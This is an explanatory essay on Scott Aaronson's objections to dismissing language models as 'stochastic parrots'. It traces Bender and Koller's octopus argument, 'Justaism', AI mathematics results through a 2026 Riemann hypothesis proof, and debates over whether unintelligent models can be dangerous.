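# Scott Aaronson's critique of calling language models "stochastic parrots"

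## What is a "stochastic parrot", and why did Aaronson object to the phrase?

"Stochastic parrot" is a phrase for a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean. Four researchers introduced the phrase in a 2021 paper about the costs and dangers of building ever larger models. Within about a year, people were using it more loosely to dismiss systems such as OpenAI's GPT series. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, objected to that looser use. He agreed that GPT predicts words but denied that this shows how capable or dangerous such a system can become.

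### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT has about 100,000 of them, according to Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t-1})

This is the probability that the token in position t is x_t, given all the tokens before it. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

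Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is", and the model gives "on" a probability of 0.50, "boiling" 0.30, "empty" 0.15 and "purple" 0.05. (These numbers are invented, and a real model would spread a little probability over thousands of other tokens.) The program picks a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.50 selects "on", one from 0.50 to 0.80 selects "boiling", and the rest of the range is divided between "empty" and "purple" in the same way. If the number is 0.62, the text becomes "The kettle is boiling". The model then computes new probabilities, perhaps 0.60 for a full stop, 0.25 for "over" and 0.15 for "dry", and the program draws again. The chance of getting "boiling over" was 0.30 × 0.25, or 0.075, so a second run from the same three words will probably end differently.

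A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of "on" rises from 0.50 to about 0.68 and that of "purple" drops below 0.01. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one.

The probabilities come from training, in which the network guesses the next token in existing text trillions of times. After it guesses, the training program adjusts the network's parameters (175 billion numbers in GPT-3) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable.

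### The octopus

The argument behind the phrase appeared a year before the phrase itself. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and the computational linguist Alexander Koller of Saarland University asked what a system could learn from text alone. NLU stands for natural language understanding.

They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. For example, a speaker can use "Open the window!" to convey a wish about an actual window. They define understanding as recovering i from e, which takes a good deal of work. A listener who hears "Never ask two China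 trips to the same party" has to figure out that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China.

A language model's training data contain expressions but not the intents behind them. Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text is enough to recover how the two are paired, so a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

In their now famous illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself. He manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but he replies "Cool idea, great job!" because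 B used to write that on similar occasions. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails at this point. When they tried the question on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story conflates two claims. The first, that the octopus does not understand, follows from the definition of understanding once we accept that he has no access to intents. The second, that he will eventually be found out, is a prediction about performance and is much less well supported. Bender and Koller defend it by saying that people keep producing new intents, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a good predictor may generalize instead of memorizing.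 Their octopus does generalize somewhat, since he notices that mangos appear in the same sorts of sentences as coconuts, but the story assumes how far this could take him without showing it.

The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations with a record of whether they succeeded. They argue that a model trained only on Java programs can't learn what running a program does. But colleagues pointed out that public Java code includes unit tests, which specify what output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner able to recognize such tests would have a partial link to meaning.

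### The 2021 paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") adapted this argument for a different purpose. They note that older language models predicted each word from about five preceding words or fewer. Newer models use far more preceding text and write paragraphs that seem coherent, but they argue that the reader supplies the coherence. The model, they say, has no intent to communicate, no model of the world and no idea who is reading. They describe it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

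That definition takes up one sentence of a fourteen-page paper. Most of the rest is about harm:

- Training costs energy and money. One procedure that the authors cite emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person, and the communities that climate change hits first are the least likely to benefit from the models.
- Datasets from the web grow too large for anyone to document, and size does not make them representative. GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men.
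- Models pick up stereotypes and abusive language, repeat them to readers, and pass them on to later models that train on the output. Inside a system that sorts or ranks people's texts, the same biases can affect decisions without anybody seeing them.
- Researchers pour effort into beating benchmarks with bigger models, at the expense of work on language understanding itself.
- Extremists could fill recruitment forums with cheap synthetic posts, so that a newcomer feels surrounded by like-minded people.
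- Fluent machine translation hides its own mistakes. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".
- Users can extract personal information from a model that has absorbed it in training.

Several of these harms require a model that writes well, because nobody would mistake clumsy posts for the work of a crowd of recruits. Bender and colleagues worry about convincing text for which no person is accountable, so even in the paper that coined it, the phrase did not imply that the systems were weak.

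Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper, and an *MIT Technology Review* headline said the paper had "forced" her out. Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists dozens of press articles on the paper and the dispute.

### Aaronson at OpenAI

Aaronson came to AI safety from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and other resources a problem demands, and especially from quantum computing. In June 2022 he announced in a blog post, *OpenAI!*, that he would start a one-year leave from the University of Texas at Austin the following week to think about what complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want. At the time, he said he didn't know. The leave stretched to two years. In *Openness on OpenAI* (May 2024), he expected to finish that summer, and according to *In Support of SB 1047*, he was back at the university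 by September 2024.

Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI was a watermark for model output, which changes how the random draw in the kettle example is made. Instead of drawing truly at random, the program uses a pseudorandom function with a secret key, which favours tokens that score high on a hidden measure. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can add up the scores over a few hundred tokens and tell that the text very probably came from the model. OpenAI never deployed the method, partly for fear of losing customers, as Aaronson recounts in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025). Google put a very similar one into its Gemini models. Bender and colleagues had asked in 2021 whether watermarks could make synthetic text detectable, so the two sides wanted much the same thing on this point.

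In a 2022 lecture, Aaronson divided people who worry about AI into two camps. He said that people in "AI ethics" worry about biased systems and about companies that misuse them for profit, while people in "AI alignment" worry that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. The two communities, he said, "despise each other". He warned that he was radically oversimplifying, but the description caught on, and the mathematician Olle Häggström used it to open his paper *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). The harms that the parrot paper describes fall mostly on the ethics side. Aaronson's colleagues at OpenAI worked on alignment, though he had already described the two sets of fears as extremes of "a single continuum".

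In *Reform AI Alignment* (November 2022), Aaronson jokingly borrows names from the branches of Judaism to contrast an "Orthodox" school around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI may destroy humanity, with a "Reform" school that includes himself. Members of the Reform school fear people who turn powerful AI into a weapon at least as much as an AI that deceives its makers. They expect a slow disaster that well-informed people see coming for decades, while the Orthodox expect a sudden one. They also want to study existing systems. Aaronson favors this because he thinks researchers in any science need either experiments or a clear mathematical theory to show them when they are wrong, and he thought alignment had neither until GPT-3. He linked small dangers to large ones in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, asking how anyone would align a superhuman intelligence if nobody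 can stop GPT from giving out bomb-making advice.

Some of the Orthodox thought the post misrepresented them. In a comment, Daniel Kokotajlo called four of its eight contrasts "unfair mischaracterizations". For example, he pointed out that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of an AI taking months, not hours or days, to become dangerous.

### Three uses of one phrase

People who call a model a stochastic parrot may be describing a mechanism in which the model assigns probabilities to tokens and a program samples from them. Aaronson does not dispute this. His watermark depends on it, and in the lecture he said that GPT-3 could form no intention beyond "predict the next token". But the 2021 wording is a little imprecise. "Stitching together sequences" that the model has observed suggests joining pieces of old text end to end, whereas the procedure picks one token at a time and can produce sentences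 that nobody has written before.

The phrase can also express a claim about understanding, that the model's words connect to nothing outside language. Bender and Koller argued for this claim, and whether it is true depends on their definition of meaning and on what the training data contain. Aaronson was not trying to prove that GPT has an inner life. When Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, Aaronson disagreed, and told Filan that the program would have played Spider-Man just as easily.

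Aaronson objected mainly to the phrase's use as a way of dismissing these systems as unable to do much, now or ever. He was already using it in that sense in June 2022, when he introduced a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker by asking whether to "dismiss these language models as mere 'stochastic parrots'". In the lecture that November he described skeptics, whom he did not name, who say that GPT only regurgitates its training data and will stop improving before it understands the real world. He said they enjoy collecting its blunders. His own favourite was GPT-3's confident answer that a two-legged cheetah would beat a four-legged zebra in a race. But GPT-3 could often answer questions that GPT-2 had got wrong, and GPT-3's failures were in turn disappearing in its successor. Aaronson therefore thought a list of one model's current blunders was a very risky basis for a case against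 AI in general.

Every model in that series predicted tokens, whether it failed or succeeded, so token prediction alone cannot explain where the failures stop or set a limit on what later models can do. Aaronson later used the name "Justaism" for arguing from "it's just a next-token predictor" to "it can't do that". Bender has since explained what she meant by the parrot. In 2022, Aaronson did not claim to know that scaling would continue to work. He took more seriously the objection that the training text might run out, since GPT had already been trained on most of the public text on the internet.

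## Why does Aaronson say the phrase settles nothing?

Aaronson thinks people constantly confuse empirical questions about AI with a philosophical one. The empirical questions are whether AI will match people at every task, take over civilization from them, or threaten their existence. The philosophical question is whether AI will ever "truly think" or only appear to. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave in Florida in February 2024, he calls these logically distinct, since someone could answer yes to all the empirical questions and no to the philosophical one, or the other way round. For example, people could tell that IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 without settling whether the machine was thinking.

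Aaronson blames much of the confusion on what he jokingly calls the religion of Justaism. Its followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" gigantic autocomplete or "justa" stochastic parrot, and conclude that AI taking over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy.

### The missing premise

Aaronson mocks this reasoning without setting it out step by step. A reconstruction would go like this:

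1. GPT is a system that picks each token according to probabilities it learned from text.
2. No system of that kind can do a certain task, such as original mathematics.
3. Therefore GPT can't do that task, and neither can any successor that works the same way.

Aaronson accepts the first line of the argument, and the third follows from the other two. But the slogan states only the first line, and the word "just" takes the place of the second. That second line is a very strong claim because it covers every system of this kind at any size, including ones nobody has built yet.

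A real argument for the second line would have to derive a limit from the mechanism. Aaronson gave a small example in the comments under a March 2023 post, *On overexcitable children*. One pass through GPT's network performs a fixed amount of computation, which depends on the network's width and depth, so we should expect the model to struggle with arithmetic on large numbers in a single pass. But if the model writes out its steps, each pass can build on the text from earlier passes, much as a schoolchild does better when forced to show her work. The model is still limited by its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once (2,000 to 32,000 tokens in the versions of that time). Aaronson pointed out that a simple program could get around this too, by storing pages of memory and fetching them whenever GPT's output called for them. The combination could then carry out any computation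 that any computer can.

Aaronson joked that people would then be using perhaps the strongest AI in existence to imitate a computer from the 1940s. The joke is the right caution, because a system that could express a computation may never learn to do so through training. Nothing here shows that GPT can prove a hard theorem, but the argument does show that predicting tokens doesn't by itself rule out any computation. Anyone who wants the second line has to base it on something else, such as what the training data lack. The octopus argument is much better than the slogan because it at least tries to do that.

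### "Seems-to"

Someone objected on Aaronson's blog that GPT only "seems-to" interpret sentences, learn, and judge moral questions. Aaronson replied sarcastically that this was great, because then GPT won't change civilization, "it'll only seem-to-change it!"

This argument works well against anyone who concludes that a model won't matter much because it doesn't really understand. If a company replaces its translators with software, the translators lose their jobs whether or not the software understands French. The argument works less well where seeming to do a task and actually doing it lead to different results. Software that only seems to diagnose cancer will miss tumours, and patients will eventually die of them. So somebody has to check whether the output is correct for each task.

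Aaronson sees Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in written conversation, as an early attempt to head off Justaism. In his retelling, Turing asks what sort of conversation would lead you to call another person conscious, with as much humour, poetry or scientific brilliance as you like. Turing then supposes that a machine has that same conversation. Aaronson calls anyone who still refuses to call the machine conscious a "meat chauvinist".

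This is slightly at odds with his claim that the two kinds of question are distinct, since Turing wants behaviour to count towards an answer to the philosophical one. The positions are compatible if behaviour is evidence of thinking but not proof of it, though Aaronson doesn't say so explicitly. He admits that Turing failed to bypass philosophy and provoked "a billion new philosophical arguments" instead.

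### One label for GPT-2 and GPT-4

In the same talk, Aaronson described what each GPT model could do in mathematics. GPT-2 struggled with grade-school problems. GPT-3.5 could do most of those but struggled with undergraduate material. GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate mathematics and science classes but struggled with the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students. He stressed that the models differed mainly in how much computing power and training data they used, even before any reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers).

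The parrot label fits GPT-2 and GPT-4 equally well, so it doesn't explain why GPT-2 fails at school arithmetic while GPT-4 passes university exams. Aaronson did not connect this difference with the label himself.

A skeptic can reply that GPT-4 is simply a bigger parrot. That may be right, but then scale explains the improvement, and the interesting question is how far scale can go. In the talk, Aaronson took seriously the possibility that progress would fizzle out, with later versions of GPT-4 getting better and better but never seeming qualitatively different from it.

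Aaronson repeated the point that year in *My pontificatiest AI podcast ever!*, which introduced a half-hour interview he had given at a festival in Hay-on-Wye. A reader named Hyman Rosen complained that Aaronson had mischaracterized skeptics. Rosen believed that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, but he doubted that LLMs would. Aaronson answered that he had explicitly said in the interview that LLMs might fall short, and had spent several minutes on the reasons. Rosen's kind of doubt doesn't rely on a magic property of mechanisms, and only evidence about LLMs can settle it.

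### Brains are mechanisms too

Aaronson also objects that the reasoning behind Justaism would show that brains don't think or learn, which is plainly false. He made this point in the Hay-on-Wye interview. Another reader, Adam Treat, wrote that people who say "it is just predicting the next token" forget that we can reduce a brain in more or less the same way. If we still want to say that the brain thinks and learns, Treat argued, we need some other criterion to explain why the AI doesn't. Aaronson called this "a superb summary of my position".

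The reconstructed argument fails when it is applied to a brain. Its premises would be that a brain is just a mass of cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another, and that no such system can do original mathematics. It would follow that no human can do original mathematics. But people do, so the second premise must be false. Without the word "just", nobody would be tempted to believe it.

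A third reader, James Cross, objected that the two reductions don't reach the same level until they get to electrons and quarks. He's right, and this limits the comparison. It defeats an argument that appeals only to mechanism, but not one that names a particular thing people have and language models lack, as Bender and Koller do with communicative intent. Bender also has her own reasons for rejecting comparisons with people.

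In *My podcast with Dan Faggella* (2024), Aaronson tentatively suggests his own candidate for what makes humans special, which is that their brains may be impossible to copy. Anyone can copy a program, rewind it and run it again, but this may not be possible with a brain, because the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics forbids perfect copies of an unknown state. He says in the comments that he'd change his mind if the evidence went against him, and the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked what evidence could. Suppose an evil scientist secretly replaces the relevant quantum state in a baby's brain with one that he has prepared and written down, so that he could in principle copy her. The baby grows up, marries and becomes a theoretical computer scientist, and nobody notices anything odd. Kosoy doubts that anyone would conclude the woman isn't conscious, and it is hard to disagree. But even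 if Aaronson is right about copying, his criterion puts no limit on what an AI can do.

### The Wright brothers and Chomsky

*On overexcitable children* is a satire in which the Wright brothers circle an Ohio cornfield in their Flyer. Local children run over to gawk, but their parents tell them that the machine is a toy, that it only "seems-to-fly", and that it sidesteps the true mystery of how birds fly. The parents also say that the brothers are greedy and secretive and that only the rich will benefit.

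Some of the parents' complaints are reasonable. They expect the machine to be useful mostly for espionage and dropping bombs, and within about a decade armies were using aeroplanes for both. Aaronson groups these worries with the denial that the machine flies, which one reader told him "feels cheap". He replied that the linguist Noam Chomsky and his allies had been filling his news feed with worse, and that at some point only satire and ridicule can restore one's sanity.

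A commenter, PublicSchoolGrad, thought this was unfair to Chomsky. The commenter wrote that Chomsky uses an LLM to transcribe speech and wouldn't deny that LLMs are useful, but that his subject is the human faculty of language. When Chomsky says that planes don't fly, he is separating an engineering question (how to get people through the air) from a scientific one (how birds do it). Building a machine that works doesn't necessarily answer the scientific question. Simulations can teach us things when we already know the principles behind them, but no simulation would have explained the drift in Mercury's orbit before general relativity. The commenter argued that we don't yet know the principles behind human language.

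This is a good defence, and Aaronson half concedes it a few comments later, replying to someone else. He says that perhaps the deepest lesson in AI since Turing is that if an AI understands something, it will be because we gave it a general rule for learning and trained it on a huge number of examples, not because we worked out what understanding is. If so, a model could become enormously useful while its makers learned very little about how people produce sentences. But then Chomsky's point is no reason to expect the model to be weak.

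### Moving goalposts and placing bets

Aaronson complains that skeptics keep changing the test. They called chess the pinnacle of human strategy until Deep Blue won, then said they had always known it would and called Go the deeper game. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the test became a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Moving a goalpost isn't always dishonest, since people really did learn from Deep Blue that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do much else. Aaronson is annoyed that people won't admit they have moved it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), he calls this a shell game and adds in brackets what the skeptics leave out. He has them say that no one ever denied AI could do this "[I did deny it]" and that they will reconsider everything when it does the next thing "[no I won't]".

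One remedy is to write the test down beforehand. The economist Bryan Caplan did so after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam, betting that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. Three months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and its training data had ended before the exam became public. Aaronson reported in March 2023 that Caplan had not yet conceded the bet, on a technicality, but had said publicly that he was wrong. Aaronson predicted that other people would change their minds one at a time, each after seeing an AI succeed at a task they had designed and cared about, until only "a tiny core of hardened ideologues" was left to explain that it was all a parrot trick.

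Aaronson also bet his friend Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, $100 that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2026. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. Aaronson won the bet on the terms he gave in his talk.

He then proposed a more general claim, which he called the Aaronson Thesis. Under this thesis, it is only a matter of years before AI "on the current paradigm" matches or beats the best human performance in any game or contest that meets three conditions: its rules are suitably objective, nobody designed it specifically to tell humans from machines, and an AI can study suitably many examples of play.

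Aaronson admits to "several weasel phrases" but calls the thesis falsifiable. It barely is, because "a matter of years" sets no deadline and the vague word "suitably" appears twice. The Olympiad fits the thesis's conditions well, since it has objective marking and decades of past problems to study. But some of the teenagers outscored the machines in 2025, so the machines' gold medals were enough to win the bet but not yet to fulfil the thesis. The thesis also deliberately leaves out a great deal. Aaronson says objective contests might not cover everything we care about, and he sets aside the physicist Roger Penrose's favourite test, to "just see" that the axioms of set theory are consistent, because he has no idea how anyone would score it.

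### From Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The obvious next test after the Olympiad was research. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that GPT-5 had helped him with a proof in quantum complexity theory (quoted in Willison 2025). Its early attempts were wrong. He explained how he knew, it tried again, and after a few rounds it gave him something better, much as a graduate student might. But he thought it almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

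Eight months later, an OpenAI model answered a question that Paul Erdős had raised in 1946. Given n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is fixed at around 10^-38. Because ε doesn't shrink as n grows, Erdős was wrong. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, this was the first AI proof that would probably have made the field's top journal if humans had done it alone. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. This matters for the thesis because a specialized theorem prover would have been weaker evidence about "the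 current paradigm".

In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (May 2026), Aaronson raises the deflating explanations himself. OpenAI's model had failed on many other problems, and mathematicians had mostly tried to prove Erdős right instead of looking for a counterexample, so perhaps AI was only finding results that people had missed. But he also imagines the prophets of both AI utopia and doom asking whether it is still prudent to call these systems stochastic parrots. When commenters told him that Erdős's problems had never been serious mathematics, he asked for the premise missing from their argument, namely what exactly they thought the ceiling would be, and why.

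He also describes an experiment on Twitter in which a user posted a real Monet, said it was AI-generated, and asked people to explain why it was worse than a real one. Many answered at length, calling it flat and emotionless, before the user revealed that it was real. The experiment suggests that some people find the faults they expect once they hear that a machine made something. It doesn't measure how well AI paints, because it included no AI painting.

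Over the next few months, new results counted against predictions of a low ceiling on AI's abilities. In September, an OpenAI model finished a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof drew on human work, and a bitter dispute over credit followed. In October, OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 more problems. On November 8, Aaronson announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI had proved a conjecture he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture rules out a class of very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data.

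The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. In its simplest form, the hypothesis says that the real number of primes between 1 and n never differs from the number this would give by much more than √n. Aaronson joked about the problem in the written version of his 2024 talk, where ChatGPT helped him create a picture and then quickly added that it was just kidding and the hypothesis was still open. Anthropic later reported that its model Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis but had unintentionally produced a new result while trying. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community verified it.

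Aaronson (2026) meant the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* ironically, and had to add a note saying so after people scolded him for using such a demeaning term. At dinner the night before, somebody had asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and he had said not to be sure of such things anymore. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 a week earlier. Yudkowsky also points out that this result is much harder to dismiss as an easy one that people had missed, because the Riemann Hypothesis was the problem they had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

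Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem in Aaronson's own field. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) expected people to keep denying that AI could have done it. He wrote that he would gladly hear from experts about technical problems, but that he was finished arguing with "the flat-earthers".

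The second line of the reconstructed argument is therefore false for original mathematics, because a system that writes one token after another has done it. A defender could reply that developers now train models heavily by rewarding correct answers, so the systems of 2026 are no longer pure text predictors like those Bender and colleagues described in 2021. That reply may work for a narrow claim about what anyone can learn from text alone, but it doesn't work for the slogan, because people kept applying it to the newer systems too.

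Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machines, because a proof is either correct or it isn't. A commenter named Chris made this point to Aaronson in May, adding that most work, including most programming, has no such clear standard of success. Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Neither has shown what will happen with tasks that nobody knows how to test.

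In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. Aaronson partly agrees. He calls the theorem proved but expects mathematicians to spend years reconstructing the ideas for themselves, and in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) he argues for keeping human understanding at the centre of the subject. All three are discussing whether people understand the proof, not whether Claude does. A Lean proof is poor evidence on that second question, because Lean checks only the form of each line, using fixed rules that don't depend on what a prime number is. The check establishes that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the system that wrote it connected the symbols to anything, let alone whether it was conscious.

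## Can a language model be both unintelligent and dangerous?

Some people who dismiss GPT as a stochastic parrot also think it is a danger to society. In early 2023, Aaronson argued that these two views are hard to reconcile. Microsoft had just added a GPT-based chat mode, codenamed Sydney, to its search engine Bing, and reporters were publishing its declarations of love and its tirades. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson observed that the ethics and alignment camps, which agreed on almost nothing else, were both starting to say that such systems should be shut down or kept from the public.

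Aaronson could follow the alignment camp's reasoning that GPT is dangerous because it works so well. He found it much harder to see how GPT could be a defective, overhyped product with no common sense and also be terrifying. He wrote that this second position seemed to contain "a strong undercurrent of contempt for ordinary users". As he saw it, the experts know better than to trust a glorified autocomplete but assume that everyone else will be fooled by it.

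He came back to the point around April 1 in *Quips are what I've got*, a reply to a commenter called Hans Holander who kept telling him that GPT was a hoax. If models are parrots and scaling won't change that, Aaronson wrote, they will hardly form plans to take over the world or help evil people form them. Customers will soon notice that the things are useless, and pausing development would only delay that moment. In the comments he reduced the charge to three beliefs:

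1. LLMs produce only rubbish, and it is laughable to think they are or will be intelligent.
2. LLMs are incredibly dangerous, and governments need to regulate or ban them immediately.
3. Most people are complete morons who will fall for a worthless scam, so the government has to protect them from themselves.

Aaronson said that anyone who believes language models produce rubbish and are also dangerous seems to need a third belief, usually unstated, that most people are complete morons. Holander called this a "triple straw man". He said that only part of what the models produce is rubbish, and that both their abilities and their unreliability make them dangerous. But he agreed that most people are complete morons, which delighted Aaronson.

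### Harm without morons

Holander conceded more than he needed to. If bad text sometimes harms someone, that is enough to get from the belief that language models are unintelligent to the belief that they are dangerous, and such harm can happen without anyone being stupid.

Tim McCormack, who commented on both posts, gave several examples. A colleague of his had found a misleading technical blog post written by ChatGPT, and following instructions like that wastes a lot of time. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had stopped accepting submissions because it was swamped with terrible machine-written stories. Even stories that didn't fool the editors had to be read, and a program can write bad stories much faster than a person can reject them. McCormack also mentioned scammers who imitate voices. A father doesn't have to be a moron to send money when he hears his daughter's voice, though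 voice cloning is a different technology from GPT.

The 2021 parrot paper has an even better example, a Palestinian man whom police arrested after software mistranslated his "good morning". Gebru explained to The Markup that the translation was so coherent that it gave no cue that anything was wrong. The harm came from the combination of fluent text and wrong meaning. Several of the paper's other harms, such as carbon emissions and leaked personal data, don't depend on anyone believing the output. Bender and her co-authors also didn't hold the first belief as Aaronson states it, since they were worried about text that reads well.

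Seth Finkelstein, another commenter, thought Aaronson took every criticism of AI as a claim about Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He wrote that "dangerous" can mean other things too. He linked to an old joke about a man in Soviet Russia who tells the KGB that his parrot is missing. When the officer says this is a matter for the ordinary police, the man says he knows, but he wants it on record that he disagrees with everything the parrot says.

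A language model can be both unintelligent and dangerous, but Aaronson's charge still applies to anyone who says that GPT is a parrot, that its successors will be parrots too, and that one of them may outwit and destroy humanity.

### Would a smarter model be safer?

Some critics said that GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid. In late March, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked whether, by that reasoning, we should scale up as fast as possible for safety reasons, since GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer.

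Holander compared this with approving unreliable aeroplanes for mass travel. A language-model researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Shani Murray that the models are intelligent enough for people to deploy them in critical applications, but less reliable than they seem.

Suppose a translation program gets one sentence in ten wrong, so no hospital uses it. Its successor gets one in a thousand wrong, and a hospital uses it for a million sentences a year. The hospital now gets a thousand mistranslated sentences a year, up from none. If the error rate keeps falling, scaling may eventually reduce the harm, and then Aaronson's question has a point. But we can't assume that the next model will do less harm just because its error rate is lower.

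Aaronson gave his fullest defence of the charge in the comments under the same post. He admitted that it is logically possible to find GPT both unimpressive and terrifying, but the ways of doing so seemed strained to him. He argued that taking over critical infrastructure, swinging elections with propaganda or designing a supervirus would all be very impressive. This is true, but he chose examples of harm that would take impressive abilities. A commenter on *Should GPT exist?* had already suggested something in between. Talking to ChatGPT felt to him like talking to someone who is bluffing through a technical interview, and a skilled con artist can do a great deal of damage without technical ability.

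Aaronson also suspected that some skeptics hated what GPT's success did to their view of the world and were using any argument against it they could find. That may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that the arguments are bad.

### "Either a galactic leap or relatively benign"

A commenter using the name De Morgan replied that Aaronson's own apparent view, that chatbots are a galactic leap and also benign, was just as hard to believe. Aaronson told De Morgan to apply his namesake's law, and said his actual view was that chatbots are *either* a galactic leap *or* relatively benign.

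De Morgan's law says that "P or Q" is equivalent to "not both not-P and not-Q". Aaronson's view is therefore equivalent to the claim that no model is both unremarkable and harmful. His critics deny exactly this, so his answer is witty but only repeats the charge. It also depends heavily on the word "relatively", since almost everything, including spam and cheating, is benign compared with extinction.

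Aaronson doesn't think a leap in AI capability would necessarily be safe. In *Should GPT exist?* he admitted that he might accept as much as a 2% risk of existential catastrophe if humanity could learn the answers to all its greatest questions. One reader multiplied that risk by the world's population and got 160 million expected deaths.

He also told McCormack that a model too weak to prove the Riemann hypothesis would presumably be too weak to invent nanotechnology that wipes out the human race. This was reasonable comfort in February 2023, but it no longer applies because Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. The proof doesn't show that Claude could design such a weapon, but ruling that out now requires a different argument.

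### Who signed the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and it cited the parrot paper. Aaronson asked the signatories whether they had been ridiculing GPT as a stochastic parrot "until approximately last week".

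The people who coined the phrase had not signed the letter. On March 31 they published a reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. They argued that the harms of AI already exist and come from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks and other ways of showing where a text or picture came from, which they had proposed in 2021. But according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

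Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the phrase "more powerful than GPT4" was unclear. Aaronson soon raised the same objection, and he didn't sign the letter either.

Aaronson's charge therefore does not fit Gebru and her 2021 co-authors, its most obvious target. They did want regulation, but his second belief does not separate "regulated" from "banned", and a rule that makes a company disclose how it built a model is far from a ban. Elsewhere, Gebru has gone further and proposed that technology companies should have to prove that their products cause no harm, as an interviewer for Communications of the ACM put it to her. Taken literally, that would keep almost any general-purpose product off the market, so Aaronson has more reason to worry about this proposal than about the statement.

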